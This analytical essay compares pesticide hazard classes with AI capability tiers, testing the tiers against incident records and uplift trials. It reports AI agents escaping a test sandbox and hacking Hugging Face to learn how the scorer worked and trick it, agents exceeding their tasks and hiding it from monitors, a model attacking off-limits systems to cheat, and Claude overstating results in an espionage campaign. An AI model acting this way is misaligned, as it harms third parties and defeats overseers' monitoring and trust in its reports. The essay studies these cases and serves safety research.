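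The largest differences probably come from the kind of exposure. Moebus and Boedeker found that in one group of insecticides, case fatality averaged 14% for intentional poisonings and 6% for accidental ones. For a single weedkiller, published figures ranged from 0.06% to 29%. The low figure came from telephone calls to American poison centres, nearly all about accidents, and the high one from Taiwanese hospitals that specialised in poisoning. Counting only the American cases that health facilities treated raises the low figure to 3.6%. The American and Taiwanese figures also differed in the people, the exposures and the method of counting.

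According to Dawson and colleagues, the rules attached to the classes aim mainly to protect farm workers and others from accidental exposure. But most deaths from pesticide poisoning are suicides. Moebus and Boedeker cite estimates of 385 million accidental poisonings a year, about 11,000 of them fatal, and 110,000 to 168,000 suicides. So the classes did badly partly because researchers tested them against a harm their designers did not have in mind, though that explanation is little help to a health ministry trying to reduce deaths.

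### The case for the classes

The Sri Lankan studies probably understate how well the classes work. Sri Lanka had withdrawn most class I products before the hospitals began recruiting patients, and the few still in use included some that manufacturers sold in weak form. Removing the most hazardous products makes the link between class and harm look weaker among those that remain. Similarly, height is a poor guide to ability among professional basketball players, although it helps explain who became a professional. As with company safeguards for AI, the harm that remains after a precaution is a poor measure of the danger before it.

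Buckley and colleagues found a "modest relationship" between class and case fatality, even with most of class I missing. Class I products looked much worse where they were still in use. Dawson and colleagues cite an Indian study in which case fatality for class I products ranged from 17% to 60%. They say that no class II product there fell within this range, which seems inconsistent with the 28% their paper gives for a class II product in what seems to be the same study. Still, the Indian results suggest that class I contained many of the worst products.

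Sri Lanka's pesticide bans give more support to the hazard classes. Dawson and colleagues report that the country withdrew all class I pesticides in the years up to 1995, and one class II product in 1998. Over the same period the number of suicides halved, and fatal poisonings fell even further. Agricultural costs and output did not suffer. The timing can't prove that the bans caused the whole fall, and including a class II product slightly weakens the test, but we would expect a large drop in deaths if class I had identified products worth removing.

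The classes were therefore more useful for prompting action than for prediction. They gave the government a defensible reason to act before anyone had counted the deaths from each product. But they were a poor guide to what to do next, because class II included both some of the most dangerous remaining products and many with very low fatality.

Sri Lanka based its next step on the hospital records. In 2008 the government decided to withdraw the three class II products that accounted for nearly half of the deaths, and it completed the bans by 2011. Dawson and colleagues had predicted that deaths from poisoning would fall by 33% to 65%, depending on which products farmers switched to. Case fatality for all pesticide poisonings fell from 10.5% in 2002–06 to 3.7% in 2013–19. Buckley and colleagues estimate that the bans alone explain a 50–60% reduction, and think better medical care also helped.

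WHO's rules already allow officials to move a product to another class if its danger to people differs from what the rat tests suggest. The researchers wanted human data to play a much larger part. Better data improved the ranking of products, but someone still had to choose a threshold. In 2010 Dawson and colleagues discussed keeping a product in class II only if its case fatality was below 10% or 15%. By 2021 Buckley and colleagues preferred 5%, with 2% as a later goal. On the median figures that Moebus and Boedeker collected, 40 of the 66 active ingredients would exceed 5%.

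### The dispute over carcinogens

Acute toxicity categories measure how strong a poison is, but the GHS categories for carcinogens measure how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. FAO says the classification gives no information about the level of cancer risk from using a substance. A weak carcinogen with strong evidence behind it belongs in a higher category than a powerful one that scientists have hardly studied.

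The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) also classifies by strength of evidence. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in its top group because the evidence that they cause cancer is convincing, but tobacco kills roughly thirty times as many people. When IARC added processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

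Boobis and colleagues (2016) called hazard-based schemes "outmoded" in the title of their paper. They argued that such schemes put agents of very different potency, such as processed meat and mustard gas, in the same category. In their view the result is health scares, needless expense and the loss of useful products. They wanted regulators to assess hazard together with dose and exposure, and to consider how a substance causes cancer, since some mechanisms have a safe dose and others may not.

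Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists had defended IARC a year earlier, in *IARC Monographs* (2015). They mainly addressed a different charge, that its expert groups were biased and overlooked weaknesses in the studies, and found it unconvincing. But their account of IARC's work is compatible with the usual defence of hazard classification, which is that finding out whether something can cause cancer is the first step, and governments then consider who is exposed to it, how much, and what to do. Exposure varies between countries and changes over time, so a single estimate by an international body would soon be out of date.

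Both sides accept that hazard and risk are different. The dispute matters most where a law acts on hazard without assessing risk. EU pesticide law, for example, normally refuses approval to an active substance in carcinogen Category 1A or 1B unless human exposure is negligible. Supporters of such a rule argue that exposure estimates are uncertain and that companies have an interest in low ones. Critics reply that it can remove a product whose real risk is tiny while a riskier substitute in a lower category stays on sale. Boobis and colleagues are right that a hazard category is a poor basis for comparing dangers. That is a reason for regulators to be careful about which duties depend on hazard categories, but not a reason to stop publishing them.

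The evidence behind the categories is also inconsistent. Karmaus cites an analysis of 121 substances in which repeat tumour tests led to the same GHS category less than half the time. In two older comparisons, tests in rats and mice gave the same yes-or-no result for only 36% of substances in one and 74% in the other.

AI companies grade models by the strength of a capability, much as acute toxicity categories grade poisons by potency. But when a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold and treats it as if it has, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, the tier also reflects the strength of the evidence. The carcinogen categories at least list "known" and "suspected" carcinogens separately, so readers can tell which hazards are proven.

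### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A chemical's toxicity does not change between tests, so if two laboratories disagree about the same compound, the difference must come from the animals, the samples or the methods. Developers retrain AI models, connect them to new tools and alter their safeguards, so a second assessment may disagree with the first because the system has changed. The boundaries between AI tiers have also been less stable than those between chemical categories. Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold within three months, while the four main oral cut-offs that Karmaus and colleagues used in 2022 were the same as in 2009. The UN revises the GHS every two years, but the recent changes listed in United Nations (2025) cover other matters, from aerosols to substances that contribute to global warming.

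Toxicologists also have thousands of repeat studies. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent of the 60% figure for AI, because independent teams rarely assess the same version of a model against the same threshold. The little evidence available gives no reason to expect better agreement. ErnestScribbler estimates that METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, compared with 1.74 for an LD50. If a tier covered a tenfold range of task lengths, about 72% of it would lie within a factor of 2.3 of an edge. The error would shift all models in the same direction, so it might not change their order, but it would still put many of them on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

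AI testers have some advantages over toxicologists. They can run a test hundreds of times on identical copies of a model, which is impossible with rats. In cybersecurity they can also test against the real target. OpenAI had Astra attack an actual browser, so there was no need to extrapolate as toxicologists do from rats to people, though a laboratory attack still differs from a criminal one. In biology the extrapolation is about as uncertain as it is for chemicals, or more so, because a written test of laboratory knowledge is very different from making a weapon. Unlike chemicals, some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

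The most important difference between regulating pesticides and AI is how regulators learn about their mistakes. Sri Lanka found the dangerous class II products because hospitals recorded thousands of poisonings, and it could then remove those products and watch the death rate fall. Each poisoning usually harms one person, so a pattern can emerge before the total becomes very large. With good enough records, AI regulators could do something similar for everyday harms such as fraud. But the catastrophes behind the highest tiers have not happened, so regulators have no record of outcomes to show that a dangerous model is in a middle tier. If that model could help someone start a pandemic, they might have no clear evidence of the wrong classification until a pandemic had begun.

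## Which tiers were harmful AI systems in?

Researchers could test the pesticide classes because Sri Lankan hospitals recorded which product each patient had swallowed. The nearest equivalents for AI are a handful of incident databases, which editors or software compile mostly from news reports, and the accounts that companies publish when their own models misbehave. Working back from a recorded harm to the model's tier tests coverage, or how much of the harm came from models that a tier scheme singles out.

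### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that searches the news in many languages. It picked up 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

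In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation formed the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence (25), errors in court filings and other formal records (19), and self-driving vehicles and robots (18). The smaller groups were sexual images (12), privacy and reputation (12), chatbots linked to violence, delusion or self-harm (11), decisions by public bodies and similar institutions (8), and pricing or employment (5). The remaining 11, or 7%, involved AI agents or cybersecurity, the closest match to what capability tiers track. No group was about biological or chemical weapons.

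Even 7% is a generous estimate. The 11 incidents include a ransomware operation driven by a language model, but also a Meta support bot that enabled people to take over Instagram accounts and a trading bot that transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user sent it a prompt in Morse code. Both bots needed only access to accounts or money to do this damage, not a dangerous skill. A scheme that also has a tier for harmful manipulation, as Google's does, could cover the 25 political incidents too, which would raise the share to 24%. But many of those were single fake videos, which fall far short of the severe harm such tiers are meant to cover.

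The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify the same database by cause and kind of harm. Its *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% for the whole data set. Companies' misuse thresholds are also about malicious actors, but 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and very few were cyberattacks. The initiative also finds that image, voice and video generators now account for about half of reported incidents, and cloning someone's voice takes none of the skills that biology, cyber or research thresholds measure.

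The tracker also sorts incidents by the EU AI Act's use classes. About 3% would fall under the Act's prohibitions and 35% in its high-risk class. Together, these two classes seem to cover far more of the recorded harm than capability tiers do, though less than half of it. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of incidents and a language model assigned the classes.

### What a count of incidents measures

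An incident count depends on how many people use a system, how often each use causes harm and how likely someone is to report it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these factors for one harm, chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage suicide or self-harm in conversations where American users seek support. It started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, extended that figure to other chatbots and applied OpenAI's rates of undesired responses.

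| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations seeking support (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Each conversation had probably become safer, though someone who saw only the database might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous. The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of only 59% to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. The estimates also count bad responses, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury.

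Automated collection can overstate the number of cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for the same harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general, three individual cases remained.

Human editors avoid most duplicates, but their interests affect which incidents get recorded. Of the 25 political incidents in Atherton's roundup, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Media attention also affects the count. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but in a survey of organisations that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both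 years. Among those that reported incidents, though, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

The biggest obstacle to testing tiers is that many incident reports don't identify the model, so no one can look up its tier. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a scam circulates on Facebook, for example, journalists can name Meta, but they rarely learn which tool made the fake video.

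Incidents inside AI companies are especially likely to be missing. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before a system's release. That could mean testing is safe, or that outsiders seldom hear when it goes wrong. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had kept quiet because the event resembled others it had already shared.

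### Five cases and their tiers

The databases do not list a model's tier, so each case has to be checked individually. The five cases below are among the most prominent of 2025 and 2026. They are not a random sample, because large companies and dramatic events get more attention.

| Case | Model and tier at the time | Setting and safeguards | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about suicide, 2024–25 | GPT-4o: Medium overall, Low in cybersecurity and biology | Public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and ordinary consumer safeguards | Lawsuits allege that it contributed to suicides and delusions |
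| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code: no tier for cyberattacks | Public product with usage monitoring | About 30 targets and a small number of successful intrusions |
| Sexualised deepfakes, from December 2025 | Grok: the main tier schemes do not cover sexual images | Public image tool, after an update that let users sexualise photos of real people | An estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
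| Other OpenAI agent incidents, mostly May and June 2026 | OpenAI agents: tier unclear | Agents acting outside their assigned tasks | Access to an Australian Medicare data portal, and thousands of edits to a wiki |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Mainly an internal research model with no published rating, plus GPT-5.6 Sol: High | Internal cyber evaluation with production safeguards off | Intrusion into 41 production servers and theft of four private code repositories |

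### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol played a smaller part, copying some private evaluation data into a public data set. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

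Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also used four accounts on four other services. The breach was serious but far from catastrophic. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounts from Hugging Face's investigation that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

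Nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated independently and identified about 700 agents that took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack*).

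The tier was somewhat informative in this case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, the week of the attack, rated Sol High in cybersecurity. A reader of that rating would have known that models like Sol could seriously damage computer systems. The research model had no public rating, but it was presumably not Critical, since Astra later became the first model with that rating.

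But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only before outside release, and this was an internal evaluation. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block risky cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running either. A model could therefore be correctly rated High and still run for days with few safeguards.

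The incident also arose from the kind of testing that capability tiers depend on. Testing a model at full strength without its safeguards creates a brief period of high risk before anyone has assigned it a tier. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Other agents that went too far

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the June breach until September. It also reported that the prime minister described the direct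 effects as minor but the incident as unacceptable. Agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

It is hard to tell what these incidents show about tiers. Some of the agents clearly had the kind of cyber skills that a High rating describes. Others mainly sent a website tens of thousands of requests, which takes little skill. The count of 19 also reflects how much OpenAI chose to publish, so a company with a worse record that disclosed less would look safer.

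Outsiders may learn of an incident without learning which model was involved. In late October, agents run by a safety-testing firm called Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name them in its report because it had not verified which ones they were.

Weak supervision is the more consistent feature of the agent cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores such cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 of them the agent did both, but it never effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had applied it. This finding is about safeguards and would apply to a model in any tier.

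### Harms that no tier tracked

Several families have sued OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT, many of which involved the model GPT-4o. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. Courts have yet to decide these claims, and it is hard to establish what caused any one person's death.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. It rated the model Medium overall because its persuasion score barely crossed the Medium threshold. The persuasion tests measured how far the model could shift people's political opinions. That is very different from how it behaves with a distressed person over thousands of messages, although a chatbot that reinforces a user's despair is also influencing that person. A Medium rating did not require extra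 safeguards, and OpenAI dropped both the Medium level and the persuasion category the following year.

Greater capability did not make this harm worse. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide until July 2025. The rate fell to about 20% after the more capable GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, and to about 8% after an update in October. The improvement came from OpenAI training the models to respond differently, which changed their propensities.

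The deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, are even further from any capability tier. In late December 2025, an update allowed users to sexualise photographs of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing.

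Other image generators could already produce such pictures, but Grok was built into a large social network, with weak limits on what users could ask for and a ready audience for the results. Neither a better measure of the model's capability nor an incident count would have shown this. A database may give one entry to an episode with hundreds of thousands of images and also one entry to a single fake photograph of a missing dog.

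### An attack with no tier to cross

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, described a group that had used the coding assistant Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

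A cyber threshold should cover this kind of harm, but Anthropic had no such threshold. Although some of its models already had ASL-3 safeguards at the time, the filters covered chemical and biological weapons. Under OpenAI's scheme, a model that could run such a campaign would have been a candidate for High. Whether a company's categories cover an event therefore depends on the scheme as well as on the harm.

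Anthropic detected the campaign through the monitoring it applies to its products generally. But because there was no tier for these skills, no published commitment specified how much protection a model with them needed.

### The defence of low coverage

On this evidence, most recorded harm falls in categories that capability tiers do not track. In several of the most prominent cases, the decisive factor was how many people used a system or what it could access. Supporters of tiers can accept this and reply that OpenAI and others designed them for rare catastrophes, as OpenAI's severity criterion shows.

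One of the larger frauds in the AI Incident Database is a Taiwanese romance scam in which prosecutors say a gang used voice-changing software to take about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's criterion, and none of the five cases above comes close either.

If the reply is right that fraud and deepfakes are not evidence against the tiers, then a year in which high-tier models caused little fraud doesn't support the tiers either. The reply also gives regulators no reason to rely on capability tiers when deciding how to spend money on the harms people now report. A ministry that wanted to reduce scams would learn more from payment records and advertising data than from a model's biology rating.

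Popularity could also explain part of the record. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million by December 2025, so it would have been involved in more incidents even if nothing about it had changed. At least eight of the 11 chatbot incidents in Atherton's roundup (about 73%) involved ChatGPT, but OpenAI also had roughly 60–75% of the web traffic to the main AI chatbots. These incidents don't suggest that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, though 11 cases are too few to rule it out.

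### Harm that safeguards prevented

High-tier models have stronger safeguards, which may have prevented harm that would otherwise appear in incident databases. Suppose a lower-tier model causes 10 incidents per million uses. A higher-tier model would cause 100, but its safeguards stop 95% of them, so only five are recorded. The higher-tier model would then look half as dangerous, even though its underlying hazard is ten times as great. But the record would be the same if that model caused only five incidents without any safeguards.

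The argument that safeguards prevented harm is hard to disprove, because its supporters can cite a clean record as proof that the safeguards work and a bad one as proof that the model needed them. The argument is credible only with evidence of what happens when the safeguards are missing.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The company also concluded that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, customers could use Sol for months without a comparable incident, and their experience would be little evidence of what the model could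 do in a less protected setting.

These results call for caution because OpenAI ran the tests itself, on a behaviour it already knew to look for, and with the monitoring system in use in August, after it had studied the incident. An alert also may not lead to action. Axios reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Even so, a hundredfold difference would be large even if the tests had overstated it considerably. Safeguards have very probably prevented some harm from models in the High tier, though nobody can say how much.

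The same evidence also counts against predicting harm from the tier alone. If a system's surroundings can change its rate of harmful behaviour a hundredfold while its tier stays the same, a regulator who knows only the tier is missing a large part of what determines the harm.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Incident reports would need to identify the model and version so that researchers could at least assign a tier. They would also need a usage figure, such as the number of conversations or hours of agent work, because dividing harm by use would remove the effect of popularity. If ChatGPT's incidents come only from its popularity, its incident rate per conversation should match that of less popular rivals with similar users.

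Telling a harmless model from a well-guarded one requires information about safeguards. Companies could publish how many attempts at serious misuse they blocked per million uses, and how the same model behaves with protections on and off. If capability tiers track a real hazard, harm with protections off should rise from one tier to the next, even if recorded harm does not. If harm with protections off stays flat too, the argument that safeguards are preventing harm at higher tiers fails. Counts of blocked attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because a strict filter also blocks innocent requests and a more famous model attracts more people testing its limits.

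Researchers would also need companies to report internal incidents under a rule that applies no matter how embarrassing the incident is. After the wiki story, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such events. The law will only partly meet this need. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting rules in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events, that they don't require publication, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. Officials may therefore be able to test the tiers before independent researchers can.

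Some harms would be hard to measure even then. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either, because attackers do not reveal themselves and failed attempts go unreported. Cyberattacks also have the most real incidents of any tracked harm, so the tiers are hard to check even where the record should be most informative.

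## Does a higher tier mean more danger?

Incident records start with a harm and trace it back to a model. We can also start with a model's tier and check how dangerous the model turns out to be. That danger depends on how much the model helps a person do harm, what it can do by itself, and how readily it does harmful things (its propensity). Companies base their tiers almost entirely on the first two, so a tier could measure a model's ability accurately and still be a poor guide to its behaviour.

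### How much models help novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

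The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

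The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

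The models in the trial had different tiers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them (*System card*, 2025). Its smaller Sonnet 4 had only ASL-2 safeguards. OpenAI had placed o3 and o4-mini below High for biology, but it treated GPT-5, which participants could use for about the last two weeks, as High. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of its critical levels. Participants could switch among these models, so the trial can't show whether a higher tier gave more help than a lower one. It does show that novices still mostly failed when they had access to some upper-tier models without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

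The same generation of models looked far more dangerous on written and computer-based tests. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

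Much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably exists because answering a question is different from doing the work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. The models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents, and a novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. A biology tier based on written tests can therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner with physical work.

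Company trials have mostly tested planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The indicator lists no uplift trial for six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zhang and colleagues report that the Anthropic trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Opus 4's stricter designation.

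A later Anthropic trial compared several models on a virology task. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants' protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. The newest model helped most, but Opus 4.6 helped less than the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol with any of the models.

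### What the novice trial leaves open

A null result (no statistically significant difference) is weak evidence of no effect when few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both groups far overestimated how often novices would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

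The trial is still informative about the tier for known weapons, because Anthropic and OpenAI define that threshold by the help a model gives people with basic technical training. Half of the participants were studying biology or a related science, so they were fairly close to the people the definitions describe. A tenfold effect on typical laboratory tasks now looks very unlikely for mid-2025 models. A 1.4-fold effect remains plausible, and might or might not count as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

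The novice trial can't show how much the same model would help an expert. It might help a trained virologist more than a novice, because the virologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because the virologist already knows most of what the model offers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting to pilot studies of expert uplift now and warns that they will be substantially harder to run. It adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like the novice one over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The participants got a fully equipped laboratory for free, whereas a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. AI might help with those steps, or the attacker might fail before starting any lab work.

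The result does not transfer to later models either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also treats as High in biology, came more than a year after the trial ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this classification on four written tests, of which Astra passed three, and says that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Two of the three tests it passed may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. The High tier for biology covers both GPT-5 and Astra, but no comparable laboratory trial shows how much their capabilities in biology differ.

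Danger can also grow below a threshold. Anthropic thinks that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it placed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, below its threshold for novel weapons. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this decision depended mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas and advice when people tested it. A reader who knew only that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold would miss how much help the company believes such models can give.

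### Do cyber ratings match what models can do to real software?

Cyber ratings are easier to check, because a model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has shown a real ability, whatever its benchmark scores. Models below OpenAI's High level gave people only modest help in a randomised trial for the UK's AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had AI tools, including o3 and GPT-5, which both predate OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity.

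The participants attempted three complete attacks on practice systems, and AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether they completed them. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Unlike the biology trial, this one left refusals in place, and half of the people with AI ran into one, so a model without safeguards might have helped them more.

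At the High level, models could do more by themselves. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. The security company Irregular then compared Sol with Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, according to the Astra system card. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the people who can fix them.

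OpenAI's own experts got similar results when they set Astra against a browser and an operating system. They could supervise the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Breaking the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but has not named the products, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the flaws were.

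These results support the ordering of the cyber tiers, although they are not fully independent evidence because OpenAI used the browser and operating system results to assign the Critical rating. On AISI's Zero Energy network, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every completed run, which supports the same order. The exact boundary is more doubtful. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, which strengthens the case for a stricter reading of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

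Documented crime is a much weaker check. Aguirre and colleagues note that the first real cases of misuse have appeared, but the best-documented one, an espionage campaign, used Claude Code, whose developer had no cyber tier. Criminals' choice of model also depends on price, access and how often the model refuses, so the most capable model may not be the one they use most. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. If it named the models, researchers could check whether attacks that use higher-tier models cause more harm.

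### The more capable model behaved better

A model in a higher tier isn't necessarily more inclined to misbehave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would do something similar again. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack, so a model that kept failing could cheat by breaking into that system. OpenAI reports that Sol, rated High and running without its production safeguards, attacked the off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra, rated Critical, never did.

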